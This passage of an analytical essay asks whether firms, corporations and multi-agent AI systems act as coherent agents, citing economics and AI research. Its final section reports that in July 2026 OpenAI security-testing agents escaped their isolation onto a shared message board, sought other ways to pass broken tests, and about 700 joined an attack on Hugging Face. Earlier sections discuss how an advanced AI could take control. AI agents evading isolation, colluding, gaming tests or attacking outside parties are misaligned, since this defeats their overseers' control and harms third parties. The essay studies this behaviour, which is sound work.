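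This is fairly direct evidence that the couples failed the coherence criterion, though apparently not because they wasted opportunities. Under Wentworth and Lorell's argument, they would agree on fixed weights in advance, whereas these couples behaved as if their weights were still open to negotiation. However, failing to reject a theory is weaker evidence than rejecting one, and other ways of making decisions might fit the same data.

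### A whole economy that passes too easily

In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Hal Varian (1982) developed a test that checks whether a list of purchases contains contradictions like the one in Carol and Dan's combined purchases, without requiring a formula for demand. He applied it to total consumer spending in the United States from 1947 to 1978 and found no contradictions. Taken at face value, this would make the American public look more like a single agent than a Canadian couple does.

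Varian saw that the test was unlikely to find a contradiction in these data. A contradiction requires two baskets that were each affordable when the other was chosen. Because the country grew richer almost every year, people could usually afford what they had bought in earlier years, but in those years they could not have afforded what they bought later.

Growth could have hidden even Carol and Dan's contradiction. The basket they chose when mushrooms were expensive would have cost 117 peppers at the earlier price, within their budget of 120. If both harvests had grown by 3% in between, that basket would have been 3% larger and cost 120.5 peppers at the earlier price, which they could not have afforded. The test would then have detected no contradiction, even though their tastes and way of trading were the same.

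Stephen Bronars (1987) proposed a way to measure how informative a pass is. He simulated shoppers who picked baskets at random from the same budgets and counted how many failed. If few random shoppers fail, passing is weak evidence that anyone is maximizing anything. By contrast, Browning and Chiappori's test rejected one kind of household and not the other, so it evidently had some power.

### One price for every neighbourhood

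Evidence on firms bears more on adaptation. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied prices at 73 American food, drugstore and general retail chains. Most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although some stores served much richer customers or faced more competition. Estimated demand differed considerably between stores in the same chain. The median chain earned an estimated $16 million a year less than it would have by setting the most profitable price in each store.

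Suppose a product costs a chain $1. If a 1% price increase reduces a store's unit sales by e%, and e is the same at every price, the most profitable price is e/(e − 1) dollars. A store where e is 2.5 should charge $1.67, and one where e is 3 should charge $1.50. If both charge $1.57, each loses less than 1% of its gross profit on the product. These small losses add up to a large total across a chain's many stores and products, but a manager who looks at any one of them may not think it worth her time.

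Differences in average prices between chains were broadly what we would expect if chains maximized profit, so a chain's overall price level seems to fit its customers. Its individual stores, however, barely respond to theirs, and uniform pricing also weakens the response when one local economy declines. By the adaptation criterion, a chain may look like an agent in a model that includes only its average price and total sales, but much less like one in a model that includes every store.

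The estimate of 16 million dollars has its own joint-hypothesis problem, because it depends on the assumption that the chain wants only the profit in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's model. People in the industry mentioned both managers' inertia and concern for the brand as reasons for uniform pricing. If customers resented paying more than people across town, a single price might be more profitable in the long run than it is in the model. Uniform pricing also doesn't make a chain incoherent, since the chain can apply the same rule everywhere without contradicting itself.

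### Selling electricity in Texas

Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, could estimate lost profit more directly. Each hour, companies in the Texas electricity market submitted schedules of how much power they would supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller had data on these bids and on the costs of the companies' power stations, so they could work out what each company should have bid.

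The best bid depends on how much power a company has already sold under contract. Suppose each unit costs 20 dollars to produce, and at a price of P dollars the company can sell 100 − P units in total. Without contracts, its profit is

(P − 20)(100 − P),

which is highest at a price of 60 dollars. If it has already sold 60 units at a fixed price, a higher market price earns more only on the remaining 40 − P. It should then maximize P(40 − P) − 20(100 − P), and the best price drops to 30 dollars. A company that keeps bidding for a price of 60 after signing these contracts will sell only 40 units, and will have to buy the other 20 at 60 dollars each to meet its obligations.

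Reliant, the largest seller, earned about 79% of the profit it could have made in this market. Several small companies earned less than a fifth of what they could have. They raised their asking prices so steeply for additional power that they sold very little of it. Hortaçsu and Puller found that the small companies' pricing raised the cost of producing the state's electricity more than the large companies' use of market power did.

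The best schedule changes with demand, contracts and rivals' bids, so a company can't stay close to it for long without adapting. Reliant's record is therefore good evidence of adaptation, and it also fits a single goal, profit, as the coherence criterion requires. The small companies may have wanted profit just as much, but Hortaçsu and Puller suggest that they had too little at stake to justify the effort of learning to bid well. A later study by Hortaçsu, Puller and two colleagues (2019) found that both company size and managers' education mattered. That makes it harder to say how much of the adaptation comes from the company and how much from the few people who write its bids.

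Size alone doesn't explain why Reliant adapted well and the retail chains didn't. A single bidding schedule could be worth a lot of money to Reliant, while a chain makes a huge number of small pricing decisions.

### Teaching management to Indian textile firms

Records can't separate causes very well, so Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Many of the firms' plants kept poor records of defects, repaired machines only after they broke and didn't know what was in their storerooms. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment, then gave randomly chosen plants four more months of free help in adopting better practices.

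Productivity in those plants rose 17% within a year, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that this added about $300,000 to each plant's annual profit. Within three years, the firms that received help had opened more plants. The practices were well known elsewhere, so the owners had been passing up a large profit for years.

In the experiment, the main obstacle to adaptation was a lack of information. Owners hadn't heard of some practices and didn't believe that others would be profitable. Once the consultants demonstrated the practices, the firms adopted many of them, much as we'd expect from someone who wanted profit and had just learned how to increase it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the firms were indifferent to consequences.

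When four of the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment began, they found that the plants had dropped roughly half the practices they had adopted. Staff often blamed directors who were too busy or the departure of a manager. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. These companies' knowledge seems to have depended heavily on particular people.

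### Which firms survive

Competition had not driven the badly managed Indian textile firms out of business. Owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant, so a well-managed firm could grow only as fast as it had relatives to put in charge. Selection is weak in the United States too. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

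Alchian and Friedman expected profit to decide which firms survive. Researchers can't distinguish profit from efficiency in most data sets, because these record a plant's revenue but not how many goods it made. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying American plants that made simple products such as bread, ice, concrete and plywood, for which the census recorded both quantity and revenue.

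Suppose one bakery makes a loaf for 80 cents and sells it for $1 because it has competitors nearby. Another spends 95 cents per loaf but charges $1.30 because it is the only bakery in its town. The first earns 20 cents a loaf and the second earns 35. A study that measured productivity by revenue would rank the second bakery higher, with $1.37 of revenue per dollar of cost against $1.25, even though the first is more efficient.

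Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that efficient plants and plants with strong demand for their products were both more likely to survive, and that demand mattered more. Efficient plants also tended to charge less, so studies that used revenue to measure efficiency had confused the two effects and understated both.

These results concern adaptation by an industry rather than by any single firm. They support Alchian and Friedman's view that profit drives selection, though the wide spread in productivity suggests that selection works slowly and leaves a good deal of inefficiency in place. A firm can also be profitable without having low costs. If a better road let customers in the second bakery's town reach the first bakery, the second would have to lower its price and might close. Until then, selection puts no pressure on it to become more efficient.

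## Comparing corporations with superhuman optimizers

Competition leaves many inefficient companies in business, but some companies do things that no individual could. Boeing's engineers can together design a modern airliner that none of them could design alone. A company can also outlive its founders, and tobacco companies made money for decades from a product that killed their customers. Such companies sound like the advanced AI that some people fear, which would pursue its goal better than any human could, at everyone else's expense. Some writers have concluded that corporations already are such systems.

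### The case for the comparison

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang's December 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI system that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea, as most adults would. Then he realized that corporations already work this way. Their managers are presumably capable of second thoughts, but the market doesn't reward them for them. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

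The novelist Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He quotes Stewart Kyd, a legal writer of the 1790s, who defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body with "perpetual succession". Employees come and go like the cells of a body, and even a chief executive who damages the company can lose her job. A company that doesn't bring in money will go bankrupt or be bought by a bigger one, so Stross thinks that all companies share the goal of making money, whatever their official purposes. He adds that the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance companies around it, kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

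Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. By Stross's own figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, which is shorter than many careers. Those figures exaggerate how quickly companies go out of business if they include companies that left the index by merging or shrinking. The road deaths are not evidence of a single agent, because nobody runs the car, oil and insurance companies as a unit.

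The comparison combines three claims: a corporation is highly capable, it is an agent, and its goal conflicts with what people want. Any of these can be true without the others. A library contains more knowledge than any person but has no goals, and a toddler is an agent without being especially capable. In the mushroom market, the lorries harmed all 1,000 traders although the market was not an agent and no trader wanted the harm.

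### Which tasks gain from more people

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines the claim about capability one property at a time. (Arbital is an online reference work, and its material on AI comes largely from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.) It argues that companies are far better than individuals at work that can be divided among many people. One team at Boeing can design the wings while another designs the electronics, so the company can probably produce a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

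Other work is hard to divide. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010, when the best humans could still beat every computer. The company could let its strongest player choose every move, but it probably couldn't play much better than she did, so it would lose to the world champion. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. The team voted on each move, and Kasparov won.

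A single game is weak evidence, and a sensible company wouldn't choose chess moves by vote. Groups did well at breaking codes in laboratory experiments, but they could check each idea immediately, whereas a Go player may not find out whether a move was good until fifty moves later.

We can estimate how much a company gains by asking many people for ideas and using the best one. Suppose each employee proposes a business plan, and the values of the plans are normally distributed with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $2 million.

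| Employees who propose a plan | Average value of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million |
| 10 | $13.1 million |
| 100 | $15.0 million |
| 1,000 | $16.5 million |
| 10,000 | $17.7 million |

Each tenfold increase in staff gains the company less than the one before. A single strategist whose average plan was worth 20 million dollars would usually beat all 10,000 employees, and the company would need about two million employees to match her.

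Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if employees thought independently and managers always recognized the best plan. People who work together tend to have similar ideas. And if the managers' estimates of a plan's value are typically off by 2 million dollars, as much as the plans vary, the plan they choose from 1,000 proposals will be worth 14.6 million on average instead of 16.5 million. They also can't benefit from a plan so unusual that it looks like a mistake to everyone who has to approve it.

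Adding staff doesn't make a company think faster. A thousand translators can translate a thousand novels in the time one translator takes to translate one, but a customer who needs a single sentence translated gets it no sooner, and may wait longer if managers have to approve it.

Arbital concludes that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executives. It notes that a company's share price often falls after the company does something stupid, which suggests that investors noticed a mistake its managers had missed. The price might also fall because the announcement revealed that business was already bad. Few companies have set up internal prediction markets to collect what their staff know, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Arbital offers examples rather than measurements, but the Indian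 textile firms fit its description, since visiting consultants saw profits that the owners had overlooked for years.

### Whether profit is the goal

The people who make a company's decisions have goals of their own, so the company may not always pursue profit, even though people who call corporations agents usually assume that it does. Suppose a plan is equally likely to earn a company $100 million or lose it $40 million, for an average gain of $30 million. If success would bring the chief executive a $1 million bonus and failure would cost her a job worth $5 million to her, she would lose $2 million on average and will probably turn the plan down. In a more extreme example from Arbital, even if murdering a rival's chief executive would increase profits, whoever arranged it would risk prison, while most of the money would go to other people.

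One might answer that these managers are failing to do what the owners want, which is to make a profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should follow their shareholders' wishes, which will generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that many companies should serve their shareholders but deny that shareholders want only a high share price.

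Many shareholders own parts of several competing companies. Suppose an airline could gain 5 million dollars by cutting its fares, but its only rival would lose 8 million. Someone who owned 1% of only the first airline would gain 50,000 dollars from the cut. If she owned 1% of both, she would lose 30,000. Shareholders may also be a company's customers or employees. As Hart and Zingales note, someone who owns shares in General Motors may prefer cheaper cars if she buys them, or higher wages if she works there.

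Shareholders have moral concerns too. A person who pays extra for an electric car because she worries about pollution might well want the companies she owns to make a similar sacrifice. Friedman's supporters would reply that companies should earn as much as they can and let their owners spend the money on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for donations to charity, but some harm is expensive or impossible to undo. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings would probably achieve more by getting Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines than by giving her dividends to a gun control campaign.

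In their model, a company can earn 100 million dollars cleanly, or 150 million by a method that does 60 million dollars' worth of damage to other people. A shareholder gives that damage a weight w, from 0 if she cares only about money to 1 if she cares about a stranger's dollar as much as her own. She votes for the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60w,

that is, if w is more than 5/6. If the damage were only 40 million, no shareholder would vote for the clean method, because the company could pollute, pay for all the damage and still have 110 million left.

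A company that always followed one such shareholder would have a consistent goal other than profit. If it has many different shareholders, its choices depend on how they vote. When the question is complicated, their majority preferences may form a cycle, as they did for Ruth, Sam and Tara.

### Goals that nobody in the company holds

Profit could still be a company's goal in practice if incentives push everyone towards it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, uses Facebook as an example. Its employees all know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but nobody has an incentive to act on this.

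Hart and Zingales show how a company can end up polluting even if all its owners would prefer the clean method. Suppose the company has 10 million shares, worth 10 dollars each if it stays clean and 15 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money offers 12 dollars a share and announces that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell for 11. Each shareholder owns so little that her decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets 12 dollars by selling now and 11 by waiting. If it fails, she still gets 12 dollars for selling and can buy her share back for 10. So everyone sells, even if all of them would have voted against the polluting method. The bidder pays 120 million dollars for a company that is worth 150 million to him.

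The process doesn't work in reverse. Someone who bought the polluting company for 150 million dollars and cleaned it up would own a company worth 100 million. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They add that it has weakened in the United States, where the courts have made such two-price offers very difficult and many companies have defences that effectively force a bidder to win a vote first. The drift may survive because many directors believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price, which Hart and Zingales think is a mistake.

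The model also assumes that shareholders stop caring about damage when they don't feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales support this with an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might visit. This shows that some people avoid moral decisions, but it is indirect evidence about how investors respond to a takeover bid. Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* reports a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for changes that may lower a company's value, so owners do sometimes oppose the drift.

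Competition complicates the argument further. Suppose a factory can make 10 million crates at 6 dollars each by a polluting method or 8 dollars each by a clean one, and the pollution does 25 million dollars of damage. When crates sell for 10 dollars, the clean method costs the owners 20 million in profit, so they vote for it only if w is above 0.8. If competition pushes the price down to 7 dollars, the polluting method earns only 10 million and the clean method loses money, so the clean choice is to close the factory. Closing costs the owners only 10 million in profit, so they vote for it if w is above 0.4. More competition therefore makes these owners more willing to stop polluting, but the industry still moves towards profit because their factory closes and the polluting ones remain, as in Alchian's argument about selection.

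The causal test could show whether incentives give a particular company a goal that its staff don't share. A social network might promote whoever does most to increase the time users spend on it, even though its engineers all wish people used it less. If advertisers began to pay a fixed fee however long people stayed, the managers might drop this rule, and the engineers would stop trying to keep users online. That would be evidence that the company had been acting for revenue. If the managers kept the rule anyway, the company's pursuit of users' time would be more like the clerk's habit of charging three times the unit cost.

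Real companies probably fall in between. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. She regards humans as pseudo-agents at best, since nobody could do the calculations that perfect maximization requires. The description fits the American retail chains, which seemed to choose sensible overall price levels but missed the extra profit from setting prices store by store.

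### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Some arguments about AI assume that systems will become more coherent as they become more intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspected that they become less coherent, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. He tested it by asking 14 scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence. Their instructions explained this as how well one could describe an entity's behaviour as optimizing "a single fixed utility function". He didn't tell the participants his theory, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

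One group of participants ranked entities by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. This disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because random differences of opinion would tend to hide a relationship between the two groups' rankings rather than create one.

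A bias that all the participants shared is harder to rule out. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because we understand fewer of their actions. Large organizations may also look less coherent than they are, because newspapers report the quarrels inside a large company or a government but rarely those inside a small charity. Size could also explain the result for organizations. A company that grows from ten employees to ten thousand can do much more, but its departments will probably contradict each other more often.

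The rankings are even less informative about whether companies are superhuman. At least one participant ranked every organization above every individual human, because organizations consist of humans and the participant didn't know how else to compare them. That ranking was based on an assumption about companies rather than on observations of what they can do.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot and its results suggestive. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, likes the survey but thinks the arguments are too weak to support its conclusions. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* would rather ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein grants that an incoherent system could be more effective than a coherent one. A small firm that consistently uses 90% of its 10 units of ability would apply 9 units to its goal, while a large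 firm that wastes half of its 100 units would apply 50.

He also proposes measuring organizations less subjectively, by the share of their staff, money or time that goes to activities not directly linked to their mission. Someone would still have to decide which activities count, since a charity's fundraising, for example, could be seen as a distraction or as part of its work.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report the survey again alongside experiments on language models released in 2025. They asked each model the same questions at least 30 times and measured how much of its error was inconsistent, meaning that its wrong answers varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the more inconsistent their errors were. Within one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest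 ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

This is a different idea of coherence from having one utility function. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and so would a rock. The formula that Hägele and colleagues use for programming tasks also, oddly, gives a model a higher incoherence score on a test the more likely it is to pass. If it passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) comes from inconsistency, and that is a fraction p of the whole. So a model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 for incoherence, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. This can't explain why errors were less consistent on longer tasks, because the models generally failed more of those tests, which would lower their scores. But it is a reason not to treat a higher score as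 evidence of weaker goals. The same problem would arise in scoring a company that gets nine orders in ten right.

### Conflict with everyone else's interests

Tobacco companies are good evidence for the third claim, that corporations can pursue goals that conflict with what people want. But Grace points out that companies' goals overlap with human goals enough that many people broadly favour having companies. Most customers buy things because they want them, and most employees take jobs because they want the wages. Companies do the most harm to people who aren't party to their contracts, or who don't understand what they are buying.

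Grace uses the comparison to test the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The argument is roughly that AI systems will pursue goals, that these goals will differ from ours, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. If we replace "AI systems" with "corporations", each step sounds fairly plausible. Yet few people think that corporations will wipe out humanity, so Grace says the argument proves too much. Anyone who defends it has to explain what makes AI different, such as greater intelligence, greater coherence or the absence of human members who could hold it back.

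Arbital lists several such differences. A company trying to turn everything into paperclips would need help from employees who don't want to become paperclips. It would also have to deal with governments, customers and other companies, whose people think about as fast as its own staff. An advanced AI might think much faster than any human, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and add computing power to a single mind instead of hiring more people who have to communicate with each other. These predictions about AI need evidence of their own, but if they are right, the fact that people have survived corporations offers little reassurance about advanced AI.

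Chiang, by contrast, thinks technologists fear a ruthless AI because they are used to ruthless companies, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon is a more serious worry. Alexander replies that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is harmless. Similarly, we can't conclude that we will never build fusion power stations just because they would resemble stars.

Although companies are made up of people, outsiders may still be unable to keep up with them. Stross mentions that Uber had been in business for eight years and spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that it was a taxi service.

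## Multi-component AI systems as single agents

According to Arbital, advanced AI is likely to differ from a company partly because one system could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Developers already build AI systems from many parts, usually language-model agents. In each agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Some collections of these agents resemble a market and others resemble a firm, but a thousand copies of one model have no close human equivalent.

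### Traders, workers and copies

Suppose a delivery company uses one AI agent to keep fuel costs down and another to keep deliveries punctual, and both must agree to any change of route. Like the pizza committee, the pair can't rank a cheap, slow route against an expensive, fast one, and no single utility function describes its choices unless the two agents make the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell propose. Such a contract may be easier for programs to make than for people. If one company owns both agents, its engineers can read their instructions, so neither agent gains by exaggerating how much a delay matters, and software can enforce the deal without a court. Agents owned by rival companies would probably keep their valuations secret and so miss some profitable deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyers and sellers do.

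In other systems, a coordinator divides a task and gives each worker a piece, much as Carol tells Dan what to do in her shop. If the workers follow their instructions, the system's choices are as consistent as the coordinator's. But an AI worker may misread its instructions or stop too early, whereas Dan understands what "wash the windows" means and can see when he has finished.

A developer can also run many copies of one model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect copies to have fewer conflicting aims than different models would. They add that AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people, and that a coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly rather than through layers of managers. Copies also start with the same beliefs, so they avoid the disagreements about probability that make people's preferences hard to merge,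 at least until they have seen different evidence.

Identical copies of an AI model needn't share a goal. If a developer tells each copy to earn as much as possible for its own customer, two copies will compete for the same money. Kirman and Koch's theorem about nearly identical consumers implies that a thousand copies with separate budgets could, as a group, buy as incoherently as a thousand different people.

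Copies may also be able to commit themselves more easily. The two business partners who couldn't contact each other might both have driven to Leeds, although they would have earned twice as much in York. Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer could each work out that the other will make the same choice, and both choose York. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each copy independently picks York 80% of the time, they both go to York 64% of the time and to Leeds 4% of the time, and otherwise miss each other. They earn 1,320 dollars on average instead of 2,000.

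### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They tried four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, the agents debated. The other two had a coordinator, and in one of these the workers could also talk to each other. Teams had the same instructions and tools as single agents, and the members of a team shared the step limit given to one agent. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task.

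| Task | One agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to a single agent's score, so +81% means the average score on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%. Across all six sets of tasks and four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

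Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between finance and Minecraft to how well the work can be divided. In a financial analysis, one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall, in that order. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

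This explanation is plausible and fits Arbital's view of companies, but six sets of tasks are too few to show whether it is right. Teams also had plenty of room to improve on finance, because a single agent did badly there. But low scores alone don't explain the gains, since a single agent did just as badly on command-line tasks and teams hardly helped there.

Kim and colleagues emphasize how much room for improvement a single agent leaves. They estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust finding. On the software and command-line tasks, this threshold held for 94% of the combinations of model and task. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. Their estimate that extra agents help less as a single agent gets better does not survive their strictest check. The result that does survive is the unsurprising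 one that teams do well on the tasks that one agent does well.

If the rule holds, better models will need teams less on any given task, but their developers will probably give them harder tasks. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Teams spend much of their effort on coordination. One agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, workers under a coordinator took 28, and workers who could also talk to each other took 44. Turns grew faster than the number of agents, and by Kim and colleagues' formula a team of ten would need about 157. This is a reason to doubt Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that the intelligence of a group of AI agents may grow with its size and how much contact its members have. But Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, and only on a fixed budget, whereas a company that hires more staff usually spends more money.

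*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using studies of how firms grow as a guide, and comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs. This is close to Coase's account of why firms stop growing. The best size depends on what one counts as a cost. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of teams of agents that build web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) when the team had about eight agents. But the team's total token use, which the customer pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

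A team's results also depend on its workers. With models from all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator were better at finding information than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. We could predict what Carol's shop would do from what Carol wanted, but we can't predict how well a team of AI agents will perform from its coordinator alone.

### Why teams fail

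*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined records of more than 200 tasks and identified 14 ways in which teams of agents failed. It grouped these into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The teams, which used the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Single agents might have failed just as often, so these rates don't show that teams are worse. A later version covers 1,642 records, and a language model did most of the sorting.

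Suppose one agent writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first. Each agent passes its own tests, but a delivery due on 3 April goes out on 4 March. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from such failures that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. The board that contradicted itself about closing a plant needed a secretary or a lawyer for the same reason.

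A coordinator can reduce contradictions in the work of AI agents. Kim and colleagues found logical contradictions in 12% to 19% of single agents' work, in 17% of the work of agents that never communicated, and in 9% of the work where a coordinator checked the results. They also report that agents working separately amplify errors 17-fold, but this figure estimates how much extra work the errors caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only from 53% to 63%.

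### Errors that copies share

A single model can contradict itself too. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent with longer reasoning. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still gave less consistent errors, with similar accuracy. So even a system with only one model may not behave like one agent with fixed aims, though giving inconsistent answers is a different failing from having no utility function.

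Copies can correct some of these errors by pooling their answers. Suppose many copies of a model estimate the price of a house. The model's estimates are 3,000 dollars too high on average, and individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4,000. In thousands of dollars, the average squared error of one copy is

3² + 4² = 25.

If we average independent estimates from 16 copies of a model, the random part of the squared error falls from 16 to 1, and the total falls from 25 to 10. Adding more copies can't bring the total below 9, because they all share the same bias. People with different training might make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

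Hägele and colleagues observed this pattern when they pooled up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions. The random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent part did not change. They warn that pooling is less practical when a system acts in the world, because actions can't be undone and retried. The agents can still vote on a plan before carrying it out, but their votes will share the model's biases.

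### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Copies of a model fail at some tasks because they reason alike. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents played a number game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told the group's size. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

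Suppose the target is 57 and all ten agents say 5. The total is 50, which is too low, so they all say 6 and reach 60, which is too high. If they keep reacting identically, they will alternate between 50 and 60 forever. To reach 57, seven of them have to say 6 while the other three say 5.

Riedl ran 600 groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a character to play, with an occupation, personality and values. In the last third, each agent received a character and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

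He tested whether each group was more than a collection of individuals by comparing two quantities. The first is how much information the group's current error (its total minus the target) provides about its next error. The second is how much information each agent's current number provides about the group's next error, added up over all the agents. If the first is larger, the group as a whole carries information that its members don't carry separately. For example, suppose two agents choose high or low at random, and the group's next total will be wrong exactly when their choices differ. Neither choice alone helps predict whether the total will be wrong, but the two together predict it perfectly. The score is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

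Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the usual 5% level, fewer than the 5% we would expect by chance if there were no effect. But the combined results of all the groups were highly significant, which suggests that many groups showed weak signs of the effect rather than a few showing strong signs. So the test is evidence about such groups in general, but we can't reliably use it to determine whether any one group is more than its members.

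The instruction to think about others led agents to settle into more distinct roles and made the numbers chosen by any three of them a better predictor of the group's next error. But the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they reached the target. Groups were more likely to succeed when their agents' actions both overlapped and complemented each other, and neither helped by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's method as a way to check the common claim that a team of AI agents is greater than the sum of its parts.

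A team's score does not measure whether the team is an agent. Suppose ten copies always make the same choice, and any one of those choices perfectly predicts the group's next error. The group as a whole then supplies 1 bit of information about that error, while the members' separate contributions add up to 10 bits, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Yet ten copies carrying out a single plan might be an excellent example of a collective agent. The two agents that chose at random scored 1 bit, even though they were not pursuing anything.

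### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how these agents organized themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

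Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they mostly asked each other for help. Within days, dozens or hundreds of them were working on shared projects meant to benefit everyone on the board, and one of these projects led to the attack.

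About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task, which became the main organizer. While it was active, the organizer sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board in that time. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the organizer. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but the organizer still complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

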